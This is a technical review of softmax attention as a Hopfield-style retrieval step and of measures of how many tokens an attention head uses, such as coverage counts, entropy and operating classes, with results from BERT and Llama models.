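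Xu and colleagues trained language models with up to a few hundred million parameters to test how weight tying affects performance. Tied attention uses about half the parameters of ordinary attention, and replacing the attention layers of Llama-style models with it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only slightly. They then let each layer take two steps, updating a token's state while the vectors it attends to stayed fixed. This consistently lowered perplexity, and some of these models beat the ordinary ones despite having fewer parameters. Three or more steps brought no consistent gain in language models, although up to eight helped on a synthetic problem. Xu and colleagues suspect that training through many steps is too difficult.

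These results show that a language model can work well under the constraint, but they don't establish that heads in ordinary models obey it. The experiments also replaced rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, with simpler position biases. Rotary embeddings make the effective matrices depend on the positions of both tokens, which complicates the derivation.

Ren and colleagues used the descent view to borrow from faster optimisation methods. Their best variant adds Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates and looks ahead before computing the next one. In a model with about 160 million parameters, this variant needed 15.7% fewer tokens to match the validation loss that standard attention reached after 3 billion tokens. But they used the output of ordinary attention in place of the gradient, without tying the matrices, so the improvement shows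 that momentum is useful in a transformer but doesn't test whether the layers descend an energy.

*YuriiFormer* (2026) extends the picture to whole transformer blocks, where attention lowers an energy of interaction between tokens and the feed-forward network lowers an energy of each token separately. The language model NRGPT removes another mismatch. Unlike ordinary transformers, it applies the same weights at every iteration and replaces the value and output matrices with a scaled product of the query and key matrices (*Energy-Based Transformers as Predictors of Reading Difficulty*, 2026).

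### One step or full convergence?

Smart, Bietti and Sengupta (2025), in *In-context denoising with one-layer transformers*, found a task in which a single attention step gives the right answer, not just an approximation to the result of convergence. The model receives a context of clean vectors drawn from some distribution, plus one more vector from the same distribution with random noise added. It must estimate the clean version of the noisy vector. The distribution changes between prompts, so the model has to infer it from the context.

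The best estimate under squared error is the average of all possible clean vectors, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy one. For Gaussian noise with variance σ², the weight of a clean vector x is proportional to exp(−‖x − ξ‖²/2σ²), where ξ is the noisy vector. If all clean vectors have the same length, normalising the weights cancels the ‖x‖² and ‖ξ‖² terms and leaves exp(xᵀξ/σ²). These are the weights in softmax attention with β = 1/σ². Smart and colleagues proved that the attention output converges to the best estimate as the context grows.

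They then trained single-head layers from random weights on vectors with 16 entries and contexts of 500 tokens. The vectors came from three families of distributions: random eight-dimensional subspaces, eight-dimensional spheres, and mixtures of eight clusters. In each case, the trained query-key and value matrices were close to multiples of the identity, and the error was close to the theoretical optimum. So the head had learned to compare the noisy vector directly with the context and average the context vectors themselves, as the Hopfield update does.

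The learned scales did not always match the theory. For the clusters, the learned β was about 5.1, while the formula for very tight clusters gives 10. Smart and colleagues mapped the error for other scales, and the trained layer lay in the same broad region of low error as the theoretical solution. For the spheres, the error depended mainly on the product of the two scales.

The trained layer performs one gradient step on a Hopfield-type energy, starting from the noisy vector. More steps can ruin the estimate. Smart and colleagues illustrate this with 20 context points on a circle of radius 1 and a noise variance of 10. Here β is 0.1, and no point can be more than 2 from the mean of the context, so β m_max² is at most 0.4. This meets the condition for a single fixed point, so every noisy vector converges to the same place. Convergence therefore removes the information about the query that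 is still present after one step.

Sargolzaei compared the two on a retrieval task. The network stores several random patterns of length 1, receives a noisy copy of one of them and must identify which it was. One version used a single attention update. The other ran the update to convergence, with training either through 20 successive updates or by a method that computes gradients directly at the fixed point. These are the results for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per entry:

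| Patterns | Entries per pattern | Chance | Optimal predictor | One update | Converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 25.0% | 80.7% | 71.1% | 25.2% |
| 8 | 32 | 12.5% | 68.8% | 53.1% | 12.1% |
| 16 | 64 | 6.3% | 58.1% | 46.5% | 6.7% |

Both training methods gave the same converged accuracy, and Sargolzaei concludes that the failure is structural. The phase transition that Koulischer and colleagues studied explains part of this failure. The optimal β for one update is 1/σ² = 4, so βΔ is also 4 for perpendicular patterns of length 1. Fixed points near single patterns appear only when βΔ reaches about 4.3 for eight patterns and 5.2 for sixteen, so at β = 4 all queries would converge to the same average.

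But a converged network could use a larger β. At a very high β, the first update would land almost exactly on the pattern with the largest overlap, and later updates would leave it there. Since the patterns have equal lengths, this is the best possible guess. For four patterns, single-pattern fixed points already appear at a βΔ of about 3.2, below 4, and training still failed. The experiment therefore shows that training did not find a converged solution, but it does not rule one out. Denoising is different because the best estimate is often an average that depends on the query, and a small set of fixed points cannot represent such an average.

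*Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (Gabet, Boursier and Boyer, 2026) makes this distinction mathematically. For data drawn from two overlapping clusters, one pass through two softmax heads can reproduce the optimal denoiser exactly in the limit of a very long context. Applying the same map repeatedly instead collapses every input to the midpoint between the two centres if the clusters are closer than a sharp threshold, and sorts inputs into clusters if they are farther apart.

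*Attention over noisy examples* (Alemanno, 2026) also separates the one-step state, which a transformer layer computes, from the fixed point, which is Hopfield retrieval. In its binary model, the keys are noisy examples of originals that the network never sees, and the goal is to recover the right original. At a low β, a single update mixes in examples of the wrong originals. At an intermediate β, it averages examples of the right original and recovers that original about as well as a majority vote among them. At a high β, it fails at this goal because it returns the closest stored example.

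Repeating attention can still help when the context itself is noisy. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (2026) first uses attention to refine the context tokens over several steps, then has the original noisy input attend to the refined tokens. Its analysis gives a finite horizon for the denoising, so the aim is again not to reach a fixed point.

### Attention that runs to a fixed point

Mathur, Pearlmutter and Plis (2026), in *Closing the Loop with Fixed-Point Self-Attention*, built layers that iterate. The values stay fixed within a layer, but each attention output supplies new queries and keys, and the loop runs until the state barely changes. A model the size of BERT-Base improved from 78.3 to 88.4 on the GLUE language-understanding benchmark and from 73.6 to 88.7 on the question-answering test SQuAD. Half the examples needed five iterations or fewer, and only 0.04% reached the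 limit of 100.

Part of the gain probably comes from the additional computation, about 1.6 times that of the baseline. When Mathur and colleagues compared a version that learns when to stop with other designs using equal amounts of computation, its lead was much smaller. It scored 88.43 on a combined measure of accuracy and computation, while a transformer that repeats whole layers scored 87.87.

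Without spectral normalisation, which limits how much the query and key matrices can stretch a vector, the GLUE score fell to 37.8 and every token hit the iteration limit. This suggests that the attention formula doesn't guarantee convergence by itself. With it, these layers reach attractors in the ordinary sense of the word. But the keys move together with the queries, so the attractor is an equilibrium of the whole text rather than a state near one of a fixed set of stored patterns. The result shows that one can train attention to converge and that this can be useful.

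### A retrieval step and an attractor network

Calling a head a retrieval step is a claim about a single pass. It requires a query, a set of keys and softmax weights that determine which values the head averages. Saying that the head retrieves one token also requires that token's score to be far enough above the rest. Standard heads can meet these conditions because the values can be unrelated to the keys and nothing has to converge.

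An attractor network must also return its output as the next query while keeping the same keys, and that output must match the new state in the energy argument. The state must stay bounded. There must also be enough updates for the state to settle, or evidence that the first update brings it close to where it would settle. A standard transformer meets none of the feedback conditions, but one can run the Hopfield update separately on the keys and query from a trained head.

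Such a test can give a different answer from the head's softmax weights. Take 64 perpendicular keys of length 8 and a β of 1/8, and compare two queries that point along the same key but have 0.5 and 0.6 times its length:

| Query length relative to the key | Weight on the key, first pass | Tokens needed for 0.90, first pass | Weight on the key, fixed point | Tokens needed for 0.90, fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
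| 0.5 | 0.46 | 53 | 0.016 | 58 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 | 46 | 0.97 | 1 |

In one pass, both queries put far more weight on the same key than on any other, and it takes about 50 tokens to reach a total weight of 0.90. With repeated updates, the shorter query ends at the average of all 64 keys and the longer one ends close to a single key. A count of softmax weights from a normal forward pass therefore describes the retrieval step but does not identify the fixed point that the query would reach.

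## How is the number of patterns a head uses measured?

The most common measure is the coverage count, the smallest number of tokens whose softmax weights for one query add up to at least 0.90. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* takes the median of this count over many queries and sorts heads into four classes by the ratio of that median to the number of tokens. If a head puts 0.70 of its weight on one of 512 tokens and spreads the rest evenly, the coverage count is 342, while other measures of the same weights give 12, 2 or 1.

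### The coverage count

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and take one head's softmax weights for one query.
2. Sort the weights from largest to smallest.
3. Add them up in that order until the sum reaches 0.90.
4. Record how many weights this took. This number is k.
5. Repeat for the other queries and for many texts, then take the median of k.

In the earlier example of "the cat slept", the two largest weights add up to 0.910, so k = 2. Because the sum starts with the largest weights, no smaller set of tokens could reach the threshold. If p_(1), p_(2), … are the sorted weights, then

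k = min { m : p_(1) + … + p_(m) ≥ 0.90 }.

Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, define the same quantity for any threshold, for practical use. A model that generates text keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, and they take up more space as the text gets longer. An engineer can use the count to see how many tokens the model must keep to retain a given share of a head's attention.

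The median can hide a split in a head's behaviour. If k is 1 for 60% of queries and 400 for the other 40%, the median is 1, while the mean is about 161. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* also plots the full distribution of k, which would reveal such a split.

### The four operating classes

For texts of N tokens, the class boundaries are N/2, N/8 and N/32:

| Class | Median k | N = 512 | N = 128 |
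|---|---|---|---|
| I | above N/2 | 257–512 | 65–128 |
| II | above N/8, up to N/2 | 65–256 | 17–64 |
| III | above N/32, up to N/8 | 17–64 | 5–16 |
| IV | up to N/32 | 1–16 | 1–4 |

*Hopfield Networks is All You Need* interprets k as the size of a metastable state. It counts an average over all tokens as a very large metastable state and a fixed point near one pattern as a very small one, which puts all three kinds of fixed point on a single scale of size. As a result, the classes don't match the three kinds. At 512 tokens, class IV allows up to 16 patterns, so a head that selects a single token falls into the same class as one that averages 16.

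The paper used the boundaries for 512 tokens in its main analysis and divided them by four for a smaller model trained on texts of 128 tokens. This scaling makes sense if a head's count grows in proportion to the length of the text. But a head that always averages ten tokens would be in class III for texts of 128 tokens and in class IV for texts of 512.

The boundaries are also set for models like BERT, in which every query can attend to all N tokens. In a model that generates text from left to right, the tenth token can attend to only ten tokens, so its k cannot exceed 10. Over a 512-token text, a head in such a model has a median k of about 231 even if it gives equal weight to every token it can attend to, so it falls in class II. Dividing each k by the number of tokens that query can attend to avoids this problem.

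### One dominant token and a long tail

Suppose a query can see 512 tokens and gives one of them a weight of 0.70. The other 511 share the remaining 0.30 equally, so each has a weight of about 0.0006. Getting from 0.70 to 0.90 takes 341 of these small weights, so the coverage count is 342. A head that typically behaves like this is in class I, together with heads that average over the whole text.

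The result depends strongly on the threshold:

| Threshold | k | Class by the same boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | IV |
| 0.71 | 19 | III |
| 0.75 | 87 | II |
| 0.80 | 172 | II |
| 0.85 | 257 | I |
| 0.90 | 342 | I |
| 0.95 | 427 | I |

After the dominant token is counted, each further percentage point of weight adds about 17 tokens. The count is just as sensitive to the largest weight. With the threshold fixed at 0.90 and the other tokens still equally weighted, raising the largest weight from 0.80 to 0.90 reduces the count from 257 to 1. This increase of one eighth moves the head from class I to class IV.

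The 0.90 threshold does not come from the Hopfield theory. In the earlier example with three patterns, a different threshold would change the β at which the count falls from 2 to 1, but not the β at which the fixed points separate.

*CRISP* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in sparse attention, a family of methods that save computation by skipping tokens with little weight. Some of these methods keep just enough tokens to reach a coverage threshold, often 0.95. When the important tokens hold less than that, the method fills the gap with background tokens. In one head of Llama-3.1-8B, one such method added 13 blocks of 128 background tokens each.

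The number of background tokens needed to fill a gap grows with the length of the text. If every background token scores a fixed amount below the top score, each has a weight of roughly 1/N in a long text of N tokens, so filling a gap of size r takes about rN tokens.

In the 0.70 example, the dominant token's scaled score is 7.08 higher than the others. With the same gap but only 128 tokens, the dominant token's weight rises to 0.904 and k is 1. With 4,096 tokens, its weight falls to 0.23 and k is 3,568. The same gap therefore puts the head in class IV at 128 tokens and in class I at 512.

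According to Yang and Li, the count stays bounded however long the text becomes if the sorted weights fall off faster than 1/j, where j is a token's rank. For example, if the weights are proportional to 1/j², six tokens are enough to reach a total weight of 0.90 in texts of both 512 and 4,096 tokens. If the weights fall off more slowly than 1/j, the count grows with the text. The condition has to hold for all ranks, so a few very large weights at the top do not guarantee a small count.

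### Exponentiated entropy and the inverse participation ratio

The entropy of the attention weights p_i is H = −Σ p_i ln p_i. If m tokens share the weight equally, H = ln m, so e^H = m. For unequal weights, e^H is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. Nguyen and colleagues call e^H the standard measure of a distribution's effective support size and trace it to a 1966 paper by L. L. Campbell. *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) uses the same relation, treating entropy as roughly the logarithm of the number of attended tokens.

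In the 0.70 example, H is 2.48 and e^H is about 12. The tail has 30% of the weight but accounts for 90% of the entropy, because the logarithm gives small weights extra influence. Entropy also depends on which tokens are counted. In LLaMA-8B, *Contribution Weights* (2026) found an average attention entropy of 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it.

Some researchers divide H by its largest possible value, ln N, to compare texts of different lengths. This gives 0.40 in the example. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses this normalized entropy by default. It also defines a version that keeps only a fixed number of the largest weights and rescales them to sum to 1 before computing the entropy. Keeping only the 16 largest weights in the example lowers the exponentiated entropy from 12 to 1.1, because this removes almost all of the tail.

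The inverse participation ratio is 1/Σ p_i². The sum of squares is the probability that two tokens drawn according to the weights are the same token. If m tokens share the weight equally, this probability is 1/m and the ratio equals m. Squaring makes small weights almost irrelevant. In the example, the dominant token contributes 0.49 to the sum and the other 511 together contribute 0.0002, so the ratio is 2.04.

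The names vary across fields. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) uses "participation ratio" for (Σλ)²/Σλ² divided by the number of tokens, where the λ are the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how differences between tokens survive an attention step. Replacing the eigenvalues with softmax weights and omitting the division by the number of tokens gives the measure described here. The eigenvalue version does not count attended tokens.

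Both measures belong to a family that ecologists use to count species, called Hill numbers:

(Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1−q)).

Setting q = 0 counts all tokens with a non-zero weight. As q approaches 1, the formula approaches the exponentiated entropy, and q = 2 gives the inverse participation ratio. As q goes to infinity, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest weight. The value never rises as q increases. In the example, the four values are 512, 12, 2.04 and 1.43. The coverage count is not in this family and can be above or below most of its members.

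### The largest weight and a fixed top set

The largest weight measures how far one token dominates. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (Santos, Niculae and colleagues, 2024) mentions it under its name in ecology, the Berger-Parker dominance index. The largest weight determines the total weight on the other tokens, but not how that total is divided among them. If the largest weight is 0.70, the remaining 0.30 could be on one other token or spread over 511.

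One can also fix the number of tokens and measure how much of the weight the highest-weighted ones hold. *ProxyAttn* (2025) uses the top 1,024 tokens, and *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) uses a sixteenth of the text. In the 0.70 example, a sixteenth is 32 tokens, which hold 0.718 of the weight.

The share of attention held by the 16 largest weights is closely related to the coverage count, k. For a single query over 512 tokens, k is at most 16 exactly when that share is at least 0.90. Unlike k, the share has no sudden jumps. When the largest weight in the example rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the share rises from 0.806 to 0.903, while k falls from 257 to 1.

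A fixed-size set of top tokens can also show whether two heads attend to the same tokens, which a count cannot. *ProxyAttn* takes the top 1,024 tokens of one head and measures how much attention weight another head gives them. It found that in long texts, heads share many of their main tokens and differ mostly in how concentrated their attention is.

### Weights above a cut-off and exact non-zeros

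Another method counts the weights above a cut-off such as 0.01, which gives 1 in the 0.70 example. But the weights sum to 1, so at most 99 of them can exceed 0.01, and a head that weights 512 tokens equally gets a count of zero. An absolute cut-off therefore works poorly for heads that average over many tokens.

Yang and Li also use a cut-off of one tenth of the largest weight. With this cut-off, all 512 tokens count when the weights are equal, and one token counts in the 0.70 example. Nguyen and colleagues instead select blocks of tokens. They always keep the first and last blocks, and they select each remaining block whose weight is above the average of the remaining blocks.

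Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so without a cut-off every token counts as used. Some alternatives to softmax, such as sparsemax, can produce zeros. Sparsemax finds the non-negative weights summing to 1 that are closest to the scores in Euclidean distance. For the scaled scores 0, 2 and 1 in "the cat slept", it puts all the weight on "cat", so the number of non-zero weights is 1.

Santos and colleagues used both kinds of count to compare Hopfield networks that stored images of handwritten digits. They started the networks from new images, then counted weights above 0.01 for softmax and non-zero weights for the sparse alternatives. At β = 0.1, 85.5% of the softmax states drew on more than ten stored images, while 88.1% of the sparsemax states drew on exactly one. At β = 1, 97.8% of the softmax states also had only one weight above 0.01. They counted after the networks had converged,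 so these results show how many stored images each fixed point draws on, whereas counts from a transformer head describe a single pass.

### When the measures agree

The next table compares the measures for five sets of weights over 512 tokens. In the fourth row, the weights outside the top three are negligible.

| Weights | Coverage count | Exponentiated entropy | Inverse participation ratio | Largest weight | Share of top 16 | Number above 0.01 |
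|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 461 | 512 | 512 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Ten share 0.95 equally, the rest share 0.05 | 10 | 14.8 | 11.1 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 10 |
| One has 0.70, the rest share 0.30 | 342 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1 |
| One has 0.70, two have 0.15 each | 3 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 3 |
| One has 0.90, the rest share 0.10 | 1 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 |

The measures roughly agree when a group of tokens shares most of the weight about equally and the other tokens have little weight in total. If m tokens share all the weight equally, the entropy and the participation ratio both give m, and the coverage count gives 0.9m, rounded up. The second row is close to this case.

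The inverse participation ratio and the coverage count disagree when a few large weights come with a long tail. The third and fourth rows have almost the same inverse participation ratio, though the remaining weight is spread over 511 tokens in the third and only two in the fourth. The coverage count clearly distinguishes these rows, but it has a different flaw. It falls from 342 in the third row to 1 in the fifth, although both heads mostly select one token.

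Nguyen and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that heads with lower entropy need fewer tokens to reach a given coverage. In the table, however, the third row has lower entropy than the second but needs 342 tokens to reach 0.90 coverage, while the second needs 10.

A head can have a long tail of small attention weights without a dominant token. Yang and Li studied scores drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In a very long text, the share of tokens needed to reach 0.90 of the total weight is Φ(1.28 − σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For σ = 1, roughly the value expected in an untrained head, this share is 61%, or about 313 of 512 tokens. The exponentiated entropy is almost the same, 0.61N, and the inverse participation ratio is 0.37N. Only about eight of the 512 weights exceed 0.01, so a picture of the weights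 would show a few bright spots even though most of the attention is elsewhere. By the same formula, a head with normally distributed scores leaves class I only when σ exceeds 1.28.

### Counting before or after averaging

The coverage count is calculated separately for each query, and the results are then combined. Some studies average the weights across queries first, which can give a very different answer. Suppose each of 512 queries puts all its weight on its own token. Every query then has a count of 1, but the average of their weights is uniform over the 512 tokens, so its exponentiated entropy is 512.

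*Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) averages attention weights before computing their entropy. Its model groups the parts of an image under 49 representatives, and each part then reads information back from them. The exponentiated entropy of the averaged weights was 20.24 for the grouping step and 37.02 for the reading step. These numbers show how evenly the model uses its representatives across an image, but a single part of the image may draw on far fewer of them. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* likewise averages the weights of all heads in a layer before computing entropy, so a layer whose heads each select a different token appears to spread its attention widely.

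### Choosing a measure

The coverage count is useful for deciding how many tokens to keep so that a head retains 90% of its attention weight. If the memory budget is already fixed, the share of attention weight held by the top tokens that fit is more useful. Exponentiated entropy describes the overall spread of attention and changes smoothly with the weights. The inverse participation ratio and the largest weight are better for finding heads that select one or a few tokens, since a long tail of small weights barely affects these measures. A cut-off on the weights identifies individually prominent tokens, and the exactly non-zero weights show which patterns enter the average at all.

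A single number can mislead on the Hopfield question of whether a head selects one token, averages a group or averages everything. In the 0.70 example, the head's output is 0.70 times the value of one token plus 0.30 times the plain average of the other 511 values. Both the largest weight (0.70) and the coverage count (342) are needed to describe this output, because either number alone would suggest only one of its two parts.

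## How many patterns do heads in trained models use?

The coverage count ranges from one or two tokens to most of the text, depending on the layer, the query and the length of the text. In BERT, many first-layer heads need more than half of the tokens to reach 90% of their weight, while many middle-layer heads need at most 16 of 512. Llama-3.1-8B, a later language model, also has a very broad first layer, but its other layers put 95% of their weight on roughly a tenth to a fifth of the text. Nobody appears to have sorted the heads of a current language model into the four operating classes.

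### The original BERT analysis

BERT is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides of them. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* examined several pretrained versions, mainly bert-base-cased, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. It classified each head by its median coverage count at the 0.90 threshold.

Different classes stood out at different depths:

| Layers | Prominent class | Median count for a head in this class |
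|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | above 256 |
| 3–5 | II | 65–256 |
| 6–8 | IV | 1–16 |
| 10–12 | III | 17–64 |

Heads in the same layer often fell into different classes, and class I also appeared in other low layers. The number of patterns that heads use is smallest in the middle of the network and rises again towards the end, where the researchers suspected that heads collect information from the lower layers for the task.

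Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, found a similar pattern across layers in BERT and its close relative RoBERTa. Many first-layer heads were broad, the middle layers were narrow, and the last two layers were broader again. But they counted the tokens needed for the weights to add up to 0.5, and most heads needed fewer than ten on average. Because reaching 0.5 takes far fewer tokens than reaching 0.90, their results support the pattern across layers but not the size of the original counts.

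They also set small attention weights to zero and found that BERT kept 99.9% of its performance at filling in hidden words with 87% of the weights removed. Broad heads may still be necessary, because a head that weights 512 tokens equally gives each about 0.002 and would lose nothing at their usual cut-off of 0.001.

### Replacing attention with a plain average

If a head averages over the whole text, its weights do not need to depend on the text's content. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* tested this by setting β to 0 in all heads of one layer at a time, which gives every token the same weight, while leaving the other layers unchanged. It then measured perplexity on about 500 sequences.

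Replacing all 12 heads in the first layer with averaging had almost no effect, as one would expect if those heads already average. Any selective heads among them therefore cannot have mattered much. Averaging generally did less damage in lower layers than in higher ones, and it did by far the most in the last layers.

Many heads in the middle layers use at most 16 tokens, so a uniform average changes their weights drastically. Yet averaging there did much less harm than in the last layers, where the typical head uses more tokens. A small coverage count therefore doesn't show that a head is important. A layer's position may also matter, because later layers can partly compensate for a change in the middle of the network, but few or none remain after a change near the end.

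### Gaussian averaging heads

The researchers then replaced the first-layer heads with heads whose weights depend only on position. In such a Gaussian averaging head, the token at position i gives the token at position j the weight

A_ij = (1/z_i) exp(−½ ((s_j − μ_i)/σ_i)²).

The N values s_j are evenly spaced from −1 to 1 and represent the positions in the text. The term z_i makes the weights sum to 1. Training adjusts a centre μ_i and a width σ_i for each position. The head therefore gives the same weights for every text, although the values it averages differ between texts.

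The curves start with widths between 0.75 and 1.25, which is broad for an interval of length 2. With 512 tokens, these widths give coverage counts of about 310 to 450, so the head begins in class I. Training can narrow the curves.

The query and key matrices of an ordinary head in BERT-base have 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 parameters. A Gaussian head for 512 tokens has 2 × 512 = 1,024, which is 96 times fewer (the paper prints 95.5). Replacing all 12 heads in the first layer removes about 1.2 million parameters, roughly 1% of the whole model. A Gaussian head needs two parameters for each position, so the saving shrinks as the text gets longer. At 49,152 tokens, both kinds of head would have the same number of parameters.

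A related design, the Random Synthesizer, also uses attention weights that don't depend on the text, but it learns each one separately. For 512 tokens, that takes 512² = 262,144 parameters per head, more than ordinary attention uses.

To test the Gaussian heads, the researchers trained a small BERT model from scratch, with 12 layers, four heads per layer and texts of 128 tokens. Using Gaussian heads in the first layer did not substantially reduce performance or change the course of learning. This result is stronger evidence than the averaging test because the model never had ordinary attention in that layer. But the test covers only one layer of a small model trained on short texts.

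### Counts in later language models

Most recent measurements come from research on sparse attention. These studies use models that generate text from left to right, and the texts are much longer than BERT's.

*Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) joined Wikipedia snippets into 50 texts of 4,000 tokens and counted how many tokens it took to reach 75% of the attention weight in Llama-3-8B, using only the last token's query. *Kascade* (Deshmukh, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how much weight the top 256 tokens hold in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MuSiQue, a question-answering dataset. *MOIRA* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) ran Llama-3.1-8B on 60 requests from LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, and counted at every step while the model generated its answers.

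| Source | Model | Text length in tokens | Share of weight | First layer | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* | bert-base-cased | 512 | 90% | Mostly more than 256 tokens | Prominent classes range from 1–16 to 65–256 tokens |
| *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* | Llama-3-8B | 4,000 | 75% | More spread out | A small number of tokens in layer 16 |
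| Deshmukh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2,300 on average | 95% | Considerably flatter | At most 256 tokens in almost all heads |
| Nguyen and Nguyen | Llama-3.1-8B | Varies by request | 95% | 68% of the text | About 20% of the text on average, 9% in several layers |

Nguyen and Nguyen report an average of 21.6% over all layers. With 68% in the first layer, the other 31 must average about 20%.

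The result of Deshmukh and colleagues roughly indicates the heads' operating classes. In a text of 2,300 tokens, 256 tokens are about 11%, below class III's upper limit of one eighth (12.5%). Reaching 90% never takes more tokens than reaching 95%. If the typical query follows this pattern, almost all heads outside the first layer belong to class III or IV.

An average of 20% would instead fall in class II, but Nguyen and Nguyen counted differently. They counted whole pages of 64 consecutive tokens because the software reads memory in blocks of that size, so ten important tokens on ten different pages count as 640. They also averaged the weights of the four heads that share one set of keys, which can make the count larger or smaller than a single head's. Their texts and threshold also differ from those of the BERT study.

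*Double-P* (2026) reports that 91.9% of LongBench samples did not reach 95% of the attention weight with a fixed budget of 8,192 tokens, the budget commonly recommended for Quest. This seems to contradict the results above, but Quest selects pages using an upper bound on their scores, so it can pick the wrong ones. The best 8,192 tokens might still have held 95% of the weight.

All three studies of later models in the table used 8-billion-parameter Llama models from 2024. These models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the studies' counts may not hold for the strongest current models.

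### Does BERT's layer pattern recur?

The broad first layer does recur in these models, including with other measures and at other lengths. At 8,000 tokens, *ProxyAttn* describes the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as very dense, and one head's top 1,024 tokens there captured relatively little of another head's weight. At 128,000 tokens, the method in *Certified Sparse Attention via Perturbed Retrieval* (2026) read a median of 2.9% of the keys in the first layer of a Llama model, about ten times the median for the other layers. The method estimates the contribution of many keys from a sample, so this percentage is not a coverage count, but it shows the same contrast between the first layer and the others.

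Attention sinks, which absorb much of the weight in many heads, could make later layers look more selective than the first. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured the sinks' share of the weight in Mistral-7B and found 84% in the third layer but only 35–39% in the first and fourteenth. Where sinks hold 84%, the remaining tokens need to add only 6 percentage points to reach 90%. But the first and fourteenth layers have similar sink shares, so a low share cannot fully explain why the first layer is broad unless the fourteenth is unusually broad too.

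There is less evidence for the rest of the BERT pattern. Deshmukh and colleagues found concentrated weights in almost all heads after the first layer, and *Tactic* (2025) reports only that earlier layers spread their weight more than later ones. Neither reports that heads concentrate their weight in the middle layers and spread it more broadly again in the last ones.

Findings about the heads in one model may not hold in another. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) measured how much each head contributes in 67 open models in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*. They weighted attention by the size of the vector the head would write for each token, so their measure reflects a head's strength rather than the number of tokens it uses. The distribution of strength across depth had a rank correlation of 0.99 between two sets of documents within a model, but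 only 0.37 between models with different architectures.

It is also unclear how much these models need broad attention in the first layer. Deshmukh and colleagues always keep full attention in that layer, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then needed only 2.5% of the tokens in each later layer to match its normal accuracy on a question-answering benchmark. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* used one limit for every layer, including the first. On standard benchmarks with about 1,000 tokens per question, the newest Llama models it tested did as well with ten keys per query as with all of them. They therefore didn't need the long tail of first-layer weights for those tasks, but the tasks may not require a summary of the whole text.

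None of these studies reports each head's median pattern count at the 0.90 threshold, so they cannot replace the operating-class analysis. Repeating that analysis on a model that generates text would require counting patterns separately for each head at many positions and adjusting the counts for the number of visible tokens.

### How the number changes with text length

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, asked how many tokens a model needs to predict text well. In every head and for every query, they kept a fixed number of the highest-weighted tokens and set all other weights to zero. They then looked for the smallest number that kept the average prediction loss within 5% of normal. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

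| Text length | Tokens needed | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| 512 | 17 | 3.3% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 3.1% |
| 2,048 | 57 | 2.8% |

The number of patterns used grows almost as fast as the length of the text, while the share used falls slowly. The model predicted the same final 128 tokens at each length, so harder targets cannot explain the increase. But the longer texts contained more useful information, because the unrestricted model predicted better with them.

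Mudarisov and colleagues kept one supporting fact fixed and surrounded it with up to 4,000 tokens of background text to separate the effect of useful information from that of competing text. The number of tokens needed to answer a question about the fact rose substantially in several models, though the effect was weak and uneven in a Qwen model. The background text lowered the rank and weight of the fact's tokens.

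Part of the requirement also comes from the total weight lost when tokens are dropped. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 often let models manage with far fewer tokens. These numbers come from applying one limit to all heads and measuring prediction loss, so they do not give the coverage count of a typical head.

The weight distribution suggests that coverage counts grow with text length too. In one text from a collection of books, the attention weights in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct roughly followed the curve a/j + b, where j is a token's rank (*Tactic*). Yang and Li's condition for a bounded count requires weights to fall faster than 1/j. If the weights followed 1/j exactly, the count at 0.90 coverage would be about 0.94 × N^0.9 for a text of N tokens, and doubling the text would multiply the count by 1.87. The few largest weights did not fit the curve well, so this estimate is more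 reliable for the count's growth than for its size.

### Retrieval heads and local heads

Some heads attend mainly to nearby tokens, while others attend to relevant material far back in the text. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates them by placing the same short passage near the beginning and end of a long document. Each head's score is the average attention weight that tokens in the later copy give to the earlier copy. The 15% of heads with the highest scores count as retrieval heads, and the rest as local heads.

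Zhou and colleagues then limited the local heads to the last 8,192 tokens and four sink tokens. After about 600 steps of additional training, the model performed almost as well as the original. They also tested RazorAttn, which needs no training, with the same share of retrieval heads. It averaged 53.0 on LongBench, compared with 53.8 for full attention. On MuSiQue, where a model must combine facts from several passages, the score fell from 38.3 to 29.2. The division works well for most tasks, but some heads outside the top 15% probably help connect distant facts.

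The type of head does not determine its coverage count. In one long passage, a retrieval head needed 8,504 of 35,483 tokens to reach 90% of the attention weight for the query token "Galápagos", because it attended to many related words. For a query for a single hidden fact, two tokens held 96.6% of the weight. By share of the text, the first result would fall in class II and the second in class IV.

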